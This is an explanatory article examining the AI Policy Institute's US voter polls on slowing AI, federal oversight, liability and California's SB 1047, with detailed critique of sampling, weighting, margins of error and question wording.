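# The AI Policy Institute's polls on slowing AI and government oversight, 2023–2025

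## The institute and how its polls are made

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) is an American think tank that polls voters about artificial intelligence and argues for stricter government control of the technology. Daniel Colson, an entrepreneur and researcher, founded it in 2023 and is its executive director. In its first poll, published that August, 72% of voters said they wanted AI development to slow down. In later polls, large majorities have supported government oversight and holding developers responsible for harm. AIPI was still publishing poll results in late 2026, on local data centers and a White House accord on superintelligence. It gives its figures to members of Congress and reporters, so people cite them in debates over legislation.

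### A pollster with a cause

AIPI stated its purpose openly in its launch release, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*. It wrote that the field lacked an organization to "both gauge and shape public opinion" and promised to fill that role. Its core mission was to show that the public "has valid concerns about the future of AI", and it meant to "pressure lawmakers to take action". AIPI planned to use its polling to gain a hearing as an expert, and to use the majorities it found to give politicians a reason to back "AI slowdown policies". It also acknowledged that voters cared less about AI than about other issues.

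The language has since changed, but not consistently. A second release from the same poll, *Poll shows voters want rules on deep fakes*, used "responsible AI policies" instead of the first release's "AI slowdown policies", but releases from December 2023 and June 2024 used the older phrase again. The AI Policy Institute now calls itself an "independent research organization" on its website. Colson separately founded and runs the AI Policy Network, a nonprofit that lobbies.

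A pollster that sets out to demonstrate public concern knows which result it wants before the first interview. This doesn't falsify anyone's answers, but it can affect choices that readers never see: which topics to ask about, which draft wording to keep, which figure to put in the headline, and whether to publish a disappointing result. AIPI's main safeguard is publishing its questions in full, so anyone can judge the wording. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a report on its June 2026 poll, AIPI says that it developed and reviewed the questions internally, with neutral ordering and balanced framing. The Program for Public Consultation (2025), a polling group at the University of Maryland, goes further by having experts from each side of a debate check that its briefings are accurate and its arguments are the strongest available.

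The best-documented funding for the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) comes from Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype and now funds a good deal of work on AI risk. Tallinn gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which asks outside evaluators to recommend grants. The *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $142,000 for AIPI, and the *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $1,635,000. On a 2026 fundraising page, AIPI put its charitable income over the previous twelve months at about $2.3 million and named individual donors as the other source. It planned to spend $3.87 million in 2026, about a quarter of it on polling, research and events. These records show that AIPI's main known funder shares its worries about advanced AI, but they begin in 2024 and so do not show who paid for the first polls.

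### From YouGov to web panels

AIPI hired the polling company YouGov to field its first two surveys, one in July 2023 and one that September for *Poll shows voters oppose open sourcing AI models* (2023). YouGov draws on an opt-in panel of people who have signed up to take online surveys. Its method note for *AI and Jobs poll results* (2023), a separate survey from September, describes "sample matching", in which YouGov starts from a random sample balanced on traits such as age, race, education and voter registration, then looks in its panel for people who resemble those in the sample.

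By the autumn AIPI was running polls itself. For *Vast Majority of US voters … Support President Biden's Executive Order on AI*, it found respondents through Lucid, an online marketplace that supplies buyers with survey-takers from many panels. In 2026 it was using Cint, which had bought Lucid. AIPI had therefore moved from one managed opt-in panel to a marketplace of them, and it never described drawing people at random from the population.

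Its releases in between give less detail about their methods, and three do not name a panel: *Voters Support Bringing EU-Style AI Regulations to the US* (December 2023), *Voters Prefer Candidates Who Want to Regulate AI* (January 2024) and *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation* (June 2024). AIPI completed the December and January polls in one day each. The December release describes its respondents as "U.S. adults" in one place and "voters" in another, which are different populations.

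After collecting the answers, the pollster weights them. Suppose people without a college degree make up 60% of voters but only 50% of respondents. Weighting counts each of them as 1.2 people and each graduate as 0.8, so that both groups match their share of voters. According to EMARKETER's *Are US Voters Excited or Concerned About the Growth of AI?* (2023), YouGov weighted the July 2023 sample by gender, age, race or ethnicity, education and region. AIPI's own polls replaced region with past vote. An *AIPI Survey* dated May 3, with no year, lists education, gender, race, the 2020 election result and "survey engagement", which it does not define. In a practice that sounds similar, AIPI's 2026 polls give less weight to respondents who fail attention checks, which are questions meant to catch people who are not reading. Weighting corrects only for the traits it uses. If people who take surveys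 for rewards feel differently about technology from others of the same age, education and past vote, that difference stays in the results.

AIPI publishes its poll results as toplines and crosstabs. Toplines list each question with the share of respondents who chose each answer. The *AIPI Toplines* (2025), from January of that year, show that 68% supported mandatory cybersecurity standards for advanced AI developers, 9% opposed them and 23% were not sure. They also include separate columns for Democrats, independents and Republicans. Crosstabs break the same answers down further, by traits such as age, race and education. For the June 2026 poll, the *AI Toplines* (2026) fill 13 pages and the *AI Crosstabs* (2026) fill 82. Both are safer to rely on than the press releases. For example, the launch release puts the share of voters who think AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe at 83% in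 its opening lines but 86% in its list of findings.

### What the margin of error implies

A margin of error is the range that random sampling alone would produce around a result. For a simple random sample of *n* people, the margin at 95% confidence is widest when opinion splits evenly, when it equals 1.96 × √(0.25/*n*), or 0.98/√*n*. Solving for *n* gives (0.98/margin)². For a weighted poll, this formula gives the effective sample size, which is the number of randomly chosen people who would have given an equally precise answer.

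Weighting reduces a poll's effective sample size, because counting some people more than others makes the estimates less precise. A standard approximation divides the sample size by 1 + *s*², where *s* is the standard deviation of the weights when their average is one. The method note to YouGov's *Immigration and Tourism Changes poll results* reports 1,129 respondents and an *s* of 0.909, which gives an effective sample of about 618 and a margin of error of 3.9 points, matching the figure YouGov published as "adjusted for weighting". The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) reports 1,330 adults and a divisor of 1.68, which also gives its published margin of 3.5 points.

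AIPI's releases do not explain how it calculates its margins of error. The table assumes that they, too, include the effect of weighting. The size of the margins supports this assumption. AIPI gave a margin of 5.0 points for a poll of 1,481 people in June 2024, while a simple random sample of that size would have a margin of about 2.5 points.

| Poll | Respondents | Published margin (points) | Effective sample size | Effective share of sample |
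|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 (YouGov) | 1,001 | ±3.3 | about 880 | 88% |
| September 2023 (YouGov) | 1,118 | ±3.2 | about 940 | 84% |
| Autumn 2023 (Lucid) | 1,132 | ±3.8 | about 665 | 59% |
| December 2023 | 1,222 | ±4.2 | about 544 | 45% |
| January 2024 | 1,021 | ±5.1 | about 369 | 36% |
| June 2024 | 1,481 | ±5.0 | about 384 | 26% |
| January 2025 | 1,228 | ±3.5 | about 784 | 64% |
| June 2026 (Cint) | 1,007 | ±4.2 | about 544 | 54% |

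The June 2024 poll has the most respondents in the table but is nearly the least precise. Each interview provided about a quarter as much information as one from a simple random sample, which suggests that the raw sample differed a lot from the electorate and that AIPI had to weight some respondents heavily.

This limits what anyone can say about change over time, though it doesn't cast doubt on a lead of 40 or 50 points. The margins of error of two polls combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so an evenly split answer would have had to move by about 6 points between June 2024 and January 2025 before chance became an unlikely explanation. Subgroup results are even less reliable. The June 2026 crosstabs include 55 Hispanic respondents, and even a perfectly random group of 55 has a margin of error of 13 points.

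### Who answers opt-in surveys

The margin of error accounts only for chance. A larger worry with opt-in panels is that some people in them don't really answer the questions. Courtney Kennedy, who oversees survey methods at the Pew Research Center, describes the problem in *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling's future?*. Anyone can sign up, participants are rewarded for finishing, and some rush through. These bogus respondents tend to choose positive answers such as "yes" or "approve", and Kennedy says that news organizations have had to retract stories based on opt-in polls as a result. Gallup also warns that opt-in panels can draw more careless responders than random samples, and found that panels differ in quality.

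Ternovski and Orr (2022), in *A Note on Increases in Inattentive Online Survey-Takers Since 2020*, examined 152,967 respondents to surveys run through Lucid between January 2020 and June 2021 and found a significant rise in people who failed attention checks. Those people also gave less reliable demographic information, which is a problem for any poll that weights by demographics because a false age or education level gives a person's answers the wrong weight.

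If 10% of a sample clicks "support" on everything and 60% of the genuine respondents support a policy, the poll will report 64% support. In that case the false answers inflate a majority that already existed. A question that asks people to choose between two named approaches has no "yes" to click, and random clicking moves a lopsided result toward an even split. Kennedy also grants that opt-in polls can come close to random-sample polls when they measure the opinion of all adults, which is mostly what AIPI measures. The serious errors Kennedy describes concern young adults and rare behaviors or beliefs, so AIPI's figures for the youngest voters deserve the most caution.

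In response to doubts about its panels, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) cites a validation study. It says in its June 2026 report that it paid YouGov in 2023 to repeat a set of its questions, with identical wording and the same target population, and that the results "tracked closely across items". The report does not list the questions or include side-by-side figures or a link to them, and AIPI does not appear to have published the data elsewhere. The study compared two opt-in sources. Close agreement would be good evidence that the marketplace did no worse than YouGov's panel in 2023, but it could not reveal an error that both shared. The study also could not test the question wording, which was the same in both polls.

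### How wording moves answers

Most people have not settled their views on AI policy, so how a question is asked can strongly influence their answers. Five effects come up repeatedly in arguments over AIPI's polls. They are easiest to see on a more ordinary subject, so the example here is a town polling its residents about a bridge toll.

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Suppose a town asks half its sample whether "drivers should pay to use the bridge", and 55% agree. It asks the other half whether "the bridge should be free to use", and 60% agree, so the two results cannot both reflect majority opinion.

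When a poll question has no middle option, people who would have chosen it have to pick a side. Most residents who think a toll is about right, for example, will pick "down" if asked only whether it should go up or down. In its May 3 survey, the AI Policy Institute asked whether AI progress should go faster or slower, with no other option, and 83% said slower. In the same poll, 50% agreed that it would be good if AI progress "was stopped or significantly slowed", while 33% disagreed and 17% were not sure. The second statement is stronger, which accounts for some of the gap, but it also let people say they were not sure.

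A one-sided description gives respondents only the reasons to support a policy. For example, the question "The toll would pay for urgent safety repairs. Do you support it?" leaves out the amount of the toll.

Unequal arguments are harder to spot, because both sides appear to get a hearing. A question about a bridge toll might say that supporters fear the bridge could collapse with people on it if it isn't repaired, while opponents think stopping to pay is a nuisance. AIPI's January 2025 poll gives some idea of how much arguments can matter. After a question on cybersecurity standards that mentioned theft by foreign adversaries but no drawbacks, AIPI asked about such requirements again with an argument for each side. The argument in favor cited national security and China, and the argument against cited burdensome regulation that would deter innovation. Support went from 68% to 64% and opposition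 from 9% to 15%. The change is modest, but people may be reluctant to reverse an opinion they gave one question earlier.

The last effect occurs after the interviews, when a pollster combines "strongly" and "somewhat" answers into one headline total. If 15% of residents strongly support the toll and 45% somewhat support it, "60% back the toll" is accurate but makes their support sound stronger than it is. In the May 3 survey, 73% agreed that tech executives cannot be trusted to regulate the AI industry themselves, including 37% who agreed strongly.

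## The 2023 polls on slowing AI, a federal regulator and liability

The 72% result that made the news came from AIPI's first poll, for which YouGov surveyed 1,001 voters between July 18 and 21, 2023. The questions covered how voters felt about AI, which risks worried them, how fast development should go, who should regulate it and several specific policies. 62% were mainly concerned about AI, 21% were mainly excited and 16% were neutral. Of seven possible risks, hackers using AI to steal their personal data worried the most people, at 81%.

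The question wordings and full response breakdowns below come from *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list of polls that the research group AI Impacts updated into January 2024.

### Four questions about slowing down

AIPI asked the same voters about the pace of AI in at least four ways, and support for slowing ranged from 82% to 49%.

| Wording | Format | For slowing | Against | Neither |
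|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We should go slowly and deliberately" or "We should speed up development" | Choice of two, after brief arguments | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| "We should slow down the development and deployment of artificial intelligence" or "We should more quickly develop and deploy artificial intelligence" | Choice of two | 72% | 12% | 16% |
| "It would be a good thing if AI progress was stopped or significantly slowed" | Agree or disagree | 62% | 26% | 12% |
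| "A legally enforced pause on advanced artificial intelligence research" | Support or oppose | 49% | 25% | 26% |

The same people answered all four questions, so the spread in results must come from how AIPI asked and what it proposed, not from who was interviewed.

"Slowly and deliberately" describes a way of working as much as a speed, and few people want important work rushed. The only alternative was to speed up, so a voter who was happy with the pace of AI in 2023 could easily have picked it. The 82% is best read as the share of voters who didn't want developers to hurry.

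The 72% question is a cleaner measure because it dropped the word "deliberately" and was only about speed. It still had no option for keeping the current pace, which was the most popular answer (39%) when the polling firm Public First offered it that March. Some of those who wanted to slow down may also only have wanted to prevent AI from speeding up, since 77% in AIPI's poll expected it to progress faster over the next two years.

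In the 62% question, AIPI asked voters to judge an outcome without saying who would bring it about. AIPI also combined stopping AI progress with slowing it significantly, two very different outcomes. Some voters saw a difference between this statement and going slowly, since 82% chose "slowly and deliberately" and 26% disagreed here, which means at least 8% of the sample did both.

Only the pause question involved a proposal for the government to force anyone to slow down. Opposition was about the same as for the "stopped or significantly slowed" statement, but many more people took neither side, so the voters who wanted to slow AI but did not back a pause could all have been undecided about it rather than against it. Supporters of a pause outnumbered opponents by about two to one, including among Republicans according to AIPI, but fell just short of a majority. AIPI left this result out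 of its launch release and reported it in the second one as "about half". The pause result, not the 72%, measures support for a law that would slow AI.

Published accounts disagree about how many voters opposed slowing AI. The AI Policy Institute's launch release reported 72% for slowing and 8% against. The Washington Examiner's *Most US voters more ‘concerned’ than ‘excited’ about artificial intelligence development* reported 82% to 8%. The Sentience Institute, a think tank that runs its own survey on AI, gave 72% to 8% in *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, and 72% to 15% for a more detailed version of the question. The pairs in the table, from AI Impacts, are the best supported. AI Impacts quotes answer options that do not appear in AIPI's releases, so it was evidently working from the toplines, and the Examiner also gives its 82% to 8% pair. AIPI probably combined the majority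 from one question with the minority from the other. The 15% fits neither of the two speed questions that AI Impacts lists, but it may have come from the question on federal regulation of AI, where the same share of voters wanted none. These discrepancies don't change the result much, since slowing led by at least 57 points in every version.

### Support for a federal regulator

Answers about who should control AI depended much less on the wording. When AIPI asked about a federal agency to regulate the use of AI, 56% supported it and 14% opposed it, and The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI* lists the remaining 30% as unsure. When AIPI gave voters brief arguments and asked them to choose between government regulation and industry self-regulation, 57% chose government and 18% chose industry. On a third question, 58% wanted thorough federal regulation and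 15% wanted the government to stay out. These differently worded questions all drew majorities of just under 60% and opposition below 20%, which is better evidence of a real preference than any single result.

The best-known oversight figure comes from the same poll and is higher, with 82% agreeing that "Tech company executives can't be trusted to self-regulate the AI industry" and 13% disagreeing. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any statement offered, may have inflated the 82%, because agreeing with this one meant expressing distrust. Many readers also took the figure to measure more than distrust of executives. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) used it as evidence that voters preferred federal regulation to self-regulation, but the poll asked about that choice directly, and 57% chose federal regulation. At least a quarter of the sample distrusted tech executives but did not choose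 government regulation when AIPI offered it.

AIPI also tested specific policies, each after brief arguments:

| Policy | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Require AI-generated images to carry proof of their origin | 76% | 9% |
| Require advanced models to demonstrate safety before release | 65% | 11% |
| Require licenses for developers, plus safety evaluations and independent audits of their models | 64% | 13% |
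| Regulate military AI internationally | 60% | 17% |
| Regulate the supply chain for specialized chips | 56% | 18% |

Requiring proof of safety before release drew 16 points more support than the pause, though it could delay new models considerably. The poll doesn't show whether voters accepted delays in exchange for safety or liked the idea of a safety test without thinking about delays. The licensing question combined three requirements, so it doesn't show how many voters would support licenses alone.

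### What "somewhat" adds to the totals

Two of the most alarming numbers in the launch release are sums of three answers.

| Question | Extremely | Very | Somewhat | Not at all | Reported total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is it that AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event? | 28% | 25% | 33% | 7% | 86% |
| How concerned are you about AI as a threat to the existence of the human race? | 24% | 19% | 33% | 18% | 76% |

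In both cases "somewhat" was the most common answer. Without it, the totals fall to 53% who thought an accidental catastrophe extremely or very likely and 43% who were extremely or very concerned about a threat to human existence. The scales were also unbalanced, with three answers that counted as concern and only one that did not. Someone who thought a catastrophe unlikely but possible had to choose between "somewhat likely" and "not at all likely". The launch release gave two figures for catastrophe, 83% and 86%. The three answers add up to 86%, so that figure is correct.

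In summarizing the second question, AIPI wrote that 76% of voters "believe" AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence, but the question measured concern. People can be somewhat concerned about something they consider very unlikely, as many are about plane crashes. A "somewhat" answer still matters, because even a modest chance of catastrophe would be a good reason for precautions, but it is weak evidence that voters expect one. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) called survey results on extinction risk "striking but misleading", because the answers varied so much with the framing.

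On this question, 78% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats said they were at least somewhat concerned. Of the full sample, 70% agreed and 11% disagreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. AIPI took that wording from a public statement organized by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and signed by many prominent AI researchers.

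### Liability and open models

For AIPI's September poll, YouGov surveyed 1,118 voters between September 2 and 6. AIPI published the results in two releases. The second, *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*, led with the finding that 73% said AI companies should be liable for harms from the technology they create, while 11% said they should not. The release paraphrases the question and does not give its exact wording.

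As worded, the question omits most of what people argue about when they write liability law. It doesn't distinguish between strict liability, where a company pays for any harm its system causes, and negligence, where it pays only for harm that reasonable care would have prevented. Voters who favored either standard could have answered yes. The question also leaves open what should happen when a user deliberately misuses a model or someone else has modified it, and which harms count, though a chatbot's bad advice and an attack on a power grid raise very different issues. The 73% shows broad support for holding AI companies responsible for the harm they do, but not for any particular liability rule.

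AIPI's own December poll found less support for liability when it asked about a specific case. People had used a model from Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, to make fake pornographic images of real people without their consent. In the poll, 53% would hold the company liable, while 26% said that only the people making the images should be responsible. Support was 20 points lower than for liability in general, even though few harms are less sympathetic than this one. The gap may be partly because the question involved users who had chosen to do the harm, but the two polls also used different samples.

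The September poll also asked about open-sourcing powerful AI models. After reading brief arguments, 47% of respondents opposed it, 23% supported it and three in ten took neither side. Open-sourcing a model usually means publishing its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can run it or train it further. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) noted that most respondents probably wouldn't know what weights were, so it simplified the question at "a slight cost of technical precision". That was sensible, but it means many voters were giving an opinion on something they had just heard about. AIPI said the poll showed "a clear consensus" for safeguards, but less than a majority opposed open-sourcing, the policy it put first in that release.

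In a related question, AIPI asked respondents to choose between keeping AI away from bad actors and giving everyone its benefits. The result was stronger, with 65% choosing the first and 22% the second. AIPI also reported that 67% thought the power of AI models should be restricted. The figure appears in the release's subheading but not in its list of findings, and the release doesn't give the share opposed or explain what "power" meant. The word could refer to what a model can do or to how much computing goes into training it, and a law would have to treat these differently.

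Two other questions appear to have offered no "not sure" option, since their answers add up to 99% or 100%. In one, 71% preferred to err on the side of caution and 29% worried that too much caution would deprive people of the benefits of AI. In the other, 68% thought companies calling for strict safety controls were trying to do what was best for the public, while 31% suspected self-interest. The second result seems at odds with voters' overwhelming distrust of tech executives in July. Voters may trust a company more when it asks for regulation than when it asks to regulate itself, or some may have had no strong view and been unable to say so.

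Voters supported a public body to audit AI by 64% to 14%, in a question that did not require them to take a side. The most intense support was for a much more modest policy, the disclosure of AI use in political ads. Of all voters surveyed, 77% supported it, and 64% strongly supported it.

### The autumn polls and European rules

In October, AIPI polled 1,132 registered voters about President Biden's executive order on AI and reported that a "vast majority" supported it. On December 13, it polled 1,222 people about the European Union's AI Act, which sets stricter requirements for riskier uses of AI. EU negotiators had reached a provisional deal on the act a few days earlier.

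After a description of the EU's AI Act, 48% of respondents said the EU should pass it, 13% said it should not, and 39% took neither position. A larger share, 64%, said the United States needed similar rules. The wording may explain the difference. According to AIPI, the US question was about testing requirements for powerful models and "prioritizing safety over speed", which someone could favor without having an opinion on what the EU should do. The 64% is therefore stronger evidence of support for testing powerful models than for the AI Act as a whole, most of which deals with other things.

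In the same poll, 75% said the government should restrict what private companies can do when training AI models. The proposal was vague, since "restrict" could cover anything from a ban on using stolen data to a limit on the size of models. AIPI also described a more drastic power, an emergency capacity to shut down the riskiest AI research, which 64% supported and 16% opposed. Support was well above the 49% who backed a legally enforced pause in July, probably because the government might never use a shutdown power, while a pause would begin at once.

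### Early objections

Criticism of the polls in 2023 was mild. AI Impacts described AIPI in its list of surveys as a "pro-caution advocacy organization", but still counted the polls among the "high-quality surveys" it knew of. It warned that Data for Progress and Rethink Priorities, two other groups that had polled on AI, might each decide whether to release a survey based on the results, but gave no such warning about AIPI.

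A more specific complaint came up that September on the forum LessWrong, in the comments on *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29, San Francisco)*, which announced a demonstration against Meta's release of its model weights. One commenter disliked the "long multi-paragraph questions" further down in a poll and felt that many of them favored caution, but thought that plenty of short questions did not have this problem and that the results were too consistent for different wording to reverse them. The commenter did not name the poll. It was very likely AIPI's July poll, because another participant in the discussion had linked to AIPI's launch release and that poll mixed short questions with ones that came after arguments.

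The July results only partly support the complaint. On speed, the question with arguments produced a larger majority for caution than the short one, 82% compared with 72%, but AIPI had also changed the answer options. On regulation, the arguments made almost no difference. After reading them, 57% chose government over industry, while 56% backed a federal agency without them. Opposition was slightly higher in the version with arguments. The 82% who distrusted tech executives, equal to the highest figure on speed, were responding to a one-sentence statement.

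In another reply in the thread, a commenter raised a doubt that better wording would not remove, writing that people often oppose a technology while it is new and strange and then come to like it once it is established.

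## The 2024 polls on binding rules and the dispute over question wording

In 2024 AIPI shifted its emphasis from how fast AI should develop to what rules should govern it. That year California legislators took up Senate Bill 1047, an AI safety bill, and its organized supporters and opponents both promoted polls on it. Support ranged from 28% to 78% depending on the question, which makes the bill a good test of how much AIPI's wording affected its results.

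### From speed to rules

In a national poll on June 1–5, AIPI described four approaches to AI, from pausing the technology altogether to letting companies develop it freely. According to *New Poll*, AIPI's release on the results, 80% preferred safety mandates and 24% preferred self-regulation. Under the mandates, companies could release a new advanced model only after a government board certified that they had accounted for extreme risks such as bioweapons and cyberattacks. Under self-regulation, companies would face prosecution if people used their models for illegal activity.

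The two figures add up to 104% before counting the other two approaches, so respondents must have been able to favor more than one, even though AIPI wrote that the question "forced voters to choose". AIPI didn't explain how in its release. The most likely explanation is that voters ranked the approaches, as they did in the same poll with priorities from a Senate plan for AI. Those results also exceed 100%, with 67% for keeping AI from adversaries, 63% for safety testing and 30% for research funding. If AIPI counted how often voters put each approach in their top two, the four shares would total 200%, and an approach ranked at random would get 50%. In that case, some of the 80% ranked a pause first.

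The lead itself probably doesn't depend on the scoring. When the AI Policy Institute offered similar options in pairs in June 2026, voters chose mandatory standards over no regulation by 78% to 8% and over a ban on more powerful AI by 66% to 21%.

AIPI shared its next national poll, of 1,040 people in late June 2024, with TIME. Among both Democrats and Republicans, 75% preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" to "moving forward on AI as fast as possible to be the first country" with extremely powerful AI. AIPI defined the careful option as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so neither option suited people who wanted both rapid progress and tight security.

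Support for caution was lower when AIPI named China as the rival. Half the voters wanted the United States to use its lead to stop any country from building powerful AI, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing, while 23% wanted to outpace China. AIPI had also made the cautious option much more ambitious, so the mention of China may not explain the whole difference. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, also found that the prospect of China leading in AI could reduce support for limits on the technology, though still only a minority favored rapid development.

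Colson told TIME that voters didn't see stopping AI as an option and distrusted giving industry free rein, so they wanted "some third way". The results fit that explanation, but AIPI's questions also included a third way and described it more attractively than the other options.

### Seven polls on one bill

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train, which was above the estimated cost of any known model. Developers would have had to assess their models for catastrophic risks, follow a written safety plan and be able to shut the models down. The attorney general could have sued a developer that ignored its plan or fell short of industry best practices if its model caused harm or imminently threatened public safety.

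The bill's co-sponsors paid for two polls. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety commissioned David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), and Economic Security Project Action, a progressive nonprofit, hired YouGov for a national poll, *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024). The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, promoted a poll by the firm Bold Decision. Adam Rosenblatt, a partner at the firm, published the questions and results in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024).

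AIPI polled Californians four times. Its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) contains the July questions, and it ran two more polls in August. *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* describes the September poll, which AIPI wrote with a critic of the bill. The late-August result comes from The American Prospect, a progressive magazine, which gave no dates, sample size or opposition figure.

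| Poll | Dates in 2024 | Respondents | Arguments in the question | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research | May 18–22 | 800 | For only | 77% | Not given |
| AI Policy Institute | July 9 | 1,000 | Both sides | 59% | 20% |
| AIPI | August 4–5 | 1,000 | Not given | 65% | 25% |
| Bold Decision (Rosenblatt) | August 9–12 | 1,005 | Against only | 28% | 46% |
| AIPI (The American Prospect) | Late August | Not given | Both sides | 70% | Not given |
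| YouGov (Economic Security Project Action) | September 11–13 | 1,136 (national) | For only | 78% | 12% |
| AIPI with Dean Ball (AI Policy Institute) | September 13–14 | 1,018 | Both sides | 62% | 25% |

The co-sponsors used nearly identical wording in their two polls. They told voters that the bill would require companies to test their most powerful systems and add "reasonable safeguards" if the tests showed that AI could shut down the power grid or help create biological weapons. This description summarized the bill's purpose fairly but left out any cost or objection.

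YouGov then asked whether Governor Gavin Newsom should sign the bill or reject it, with no "not sure" option, and 80% said he should sign. Support was 2 points higher than on the previous question and opposition was 8 points higher, so most of the undecided respondents seem to have leaned against the bill when they had to choose. The sponsor's headline, Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024), used the 80% figure.

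### AIPI's questions in July and August

In July, AIPI described SB 1047 as requiring safety tests and making developers liable if their models caused catastrophic harm and they "did not take appropriate precautions". It said that supporters feared cyberattacks and biological weapons, while opponents thought supporters were "fear mongering" and expected the bill to harm innovation, create red tape, drive companies out of California and hit small and open-source developers hardest.

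The opponents' case ran three sentences to the supporters' two, and it came last. But "fear mongering" is an accusation rather than a reason to vote against a bill, and it makes the people using it sound dismissive. AIPI also left out the Frontier Model Division, a new state agency that the bill, as then written, would have created. When AIPI asked about the division separately, 53% supported it and 13% opposed it, the lowest support for any of the eight provisions tested. Omitting the $100 million threshold didn't help the bill, though, because mentioning it would have weakened the argument about small developers.

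Support was lower when AIPI asked what politicians should do with the bill. While 59% supported the bill as described, 52% wanted Newsom to sign it and 47% wanted their legislators to vote for it. Opposition also fell, to about 15%, because more people said they weren't sure. Some of the 59% apparently liked the description but weren't ready to endorse the law. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, nonetheless called the support "broad and overwhelming" in *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024).

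Liability drew more support than the bill as a whole. In the AI Policy Institute's (2024) crosstabs, 70% supported holding developers of large models liable for catastrophic harms, 9% opposed it and 20% were not sure. Support was 80% among Democrats, 63% among Republicans and 60% among independents. Overall support was close to the 73% who favored liability for AI companies in September 2023, but the new question named a type of harm. It also left out the condition about precautions, so respondents endorsed a stricter rule than the one AIPI had first described to them.

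The AI Policy Institute's press release on this poll, *New Poll*, mixed up some of the provisions. It reported 73% support for mandatory testing, but the toplines show 67% for testing and 73% for emergency shutdown. It also reported that 60% of tech workers supported liability, but the crosstabs show 73%. The second error made AIPI's case look weaker, which suggests the mistakes were careless rather than deliberate.

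By early August, support had risen from 59% to 65%, according to AIPI, but opposition had also risen, from 20% to 25%. Support's lead barely changed, from 39 points to 40, while the share taking neither side fell from 22% to about 10%. Californians may have been making up their minds, or AIPI may have made it harder to say "not sure". The increase to 70% support later that month is hard to interpret without an opposition figure. AIPI's late-August question opened with the same sentence as in July, so the new description of the bill can't explain the increase.

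Much of the early-August poll concerned amendments proposed by the AI company Anthropic. In the poll, 17% agreed with holding companies liable only after a catastrophe, while 69% wanted the state to enforce safety standards before any harm occurred. That wording makes Anthropic's position sound like waiting for disaster, though a defender might have said that the threat of a lawsuit makes companies careful in advance. Voters also wanted to keep the Frontier Model Division, by 56% to 16%, but Wiener removed it from the bill on August 15.

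### The Chamber of Commerce's question

Bold Decision got the opposite result by describing the bill very differently. Rosenblatt told respondents that SB 1047 would create an agency "to determine how AI models can be developed" and that "small startup companies" could face fines of tens of millions of dollars for disobeying "state bureaucrats". He added that some people expected such regulations to push investment and jobs out of California. He gave no argument for the bill and didn't mention safety, testing or catastrophic harm.

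The claim about startups was the worst error, since few small companies could spend $100 million training a model. The claim about an agency had some basis, because Wiener did not remove the Frontier Model Division until three days after the poll ended. But the division was meant to oversee compliance with safety requirements. Just before asking about the bill, Bold Decision also told respondents that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs, then asked how important it was for the state to lead the industry.

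A Chamber representative told The American Prospect that the wording came directly from the bill and highlighted its financial penalties. Wiener called it a "manipulative push poll question" about "a made-up bill". A push poll is, strictly, campaigning disguised as a survey, but Wiener used the term to mean an extremely leading question. A Democratic strategist with no connection to the bill told the magazine it was surprising that such a question produced only 46% opposition. The strategist thought AIPI's version was "a much fairer question", but acknowledged that people could dispute its choice of arguments.

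Rosenblatt also said in the summary that voters expressed "great concern" that bills like SB 1047 would hurt innovation and jobs, but none of the five published questions measured that concern. Bold Decision had given respondents that argument and then asked their opinion of the bill.

### A question written with a critic

AIPI ran its September poll in response to criticism of the earlier polling, though its release does not name the critics. Colson wrote the questions with Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who opposed the bill. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, an article on Wiener's next AI bill, later described Ball as a "prominent SB 1047 critic" who had also served as a White House AI adviser. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that published an account from the bill's supporters, called the poll an "adversarial collaboration",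 a study designed jointly by people who disagree.

Colson and Ball described the bill in drier terms, saying it would require safety protocols, audits and certification, create a state board and let the attorney general bring civil actions. Their description did not mention catastrophic harm or appropriate precautions. They also dropped the accusation of fear mongering and gave opponents a more serious argument, that the bill could concentrate power in the AI industry by harming open-source AI, which opponents considered essential for competition and safety research. They kept the supporters' warning about cyberattacks and biological weapons but put it after the opponents' argument. The question did include the bill's full name, which begins "Safe and Secure Innovation" and may have helped the bill a little.

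With this wording, 62% of likely voters supported the bill, including majorities of Democrats (68%), independents (58%) and Republicans (53%), and 25% opposed it. Support was 3 points higher than in July and 3 points lower than in early August, and both differences were well within the margins of error. If AIPI's earlier descriptions had created the majority, it should have shrunk or disappeared.

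The poll's other questions were less favorable to the bill:

| What respondents considered | For the bill | Against | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description and brief arguments | 62% | 25% | 13% |
| Fuller arguments from both sides | 54% | 28% | 18% |
| Named supporters and opponents, with their reasons | 48% | 33% | 19% |

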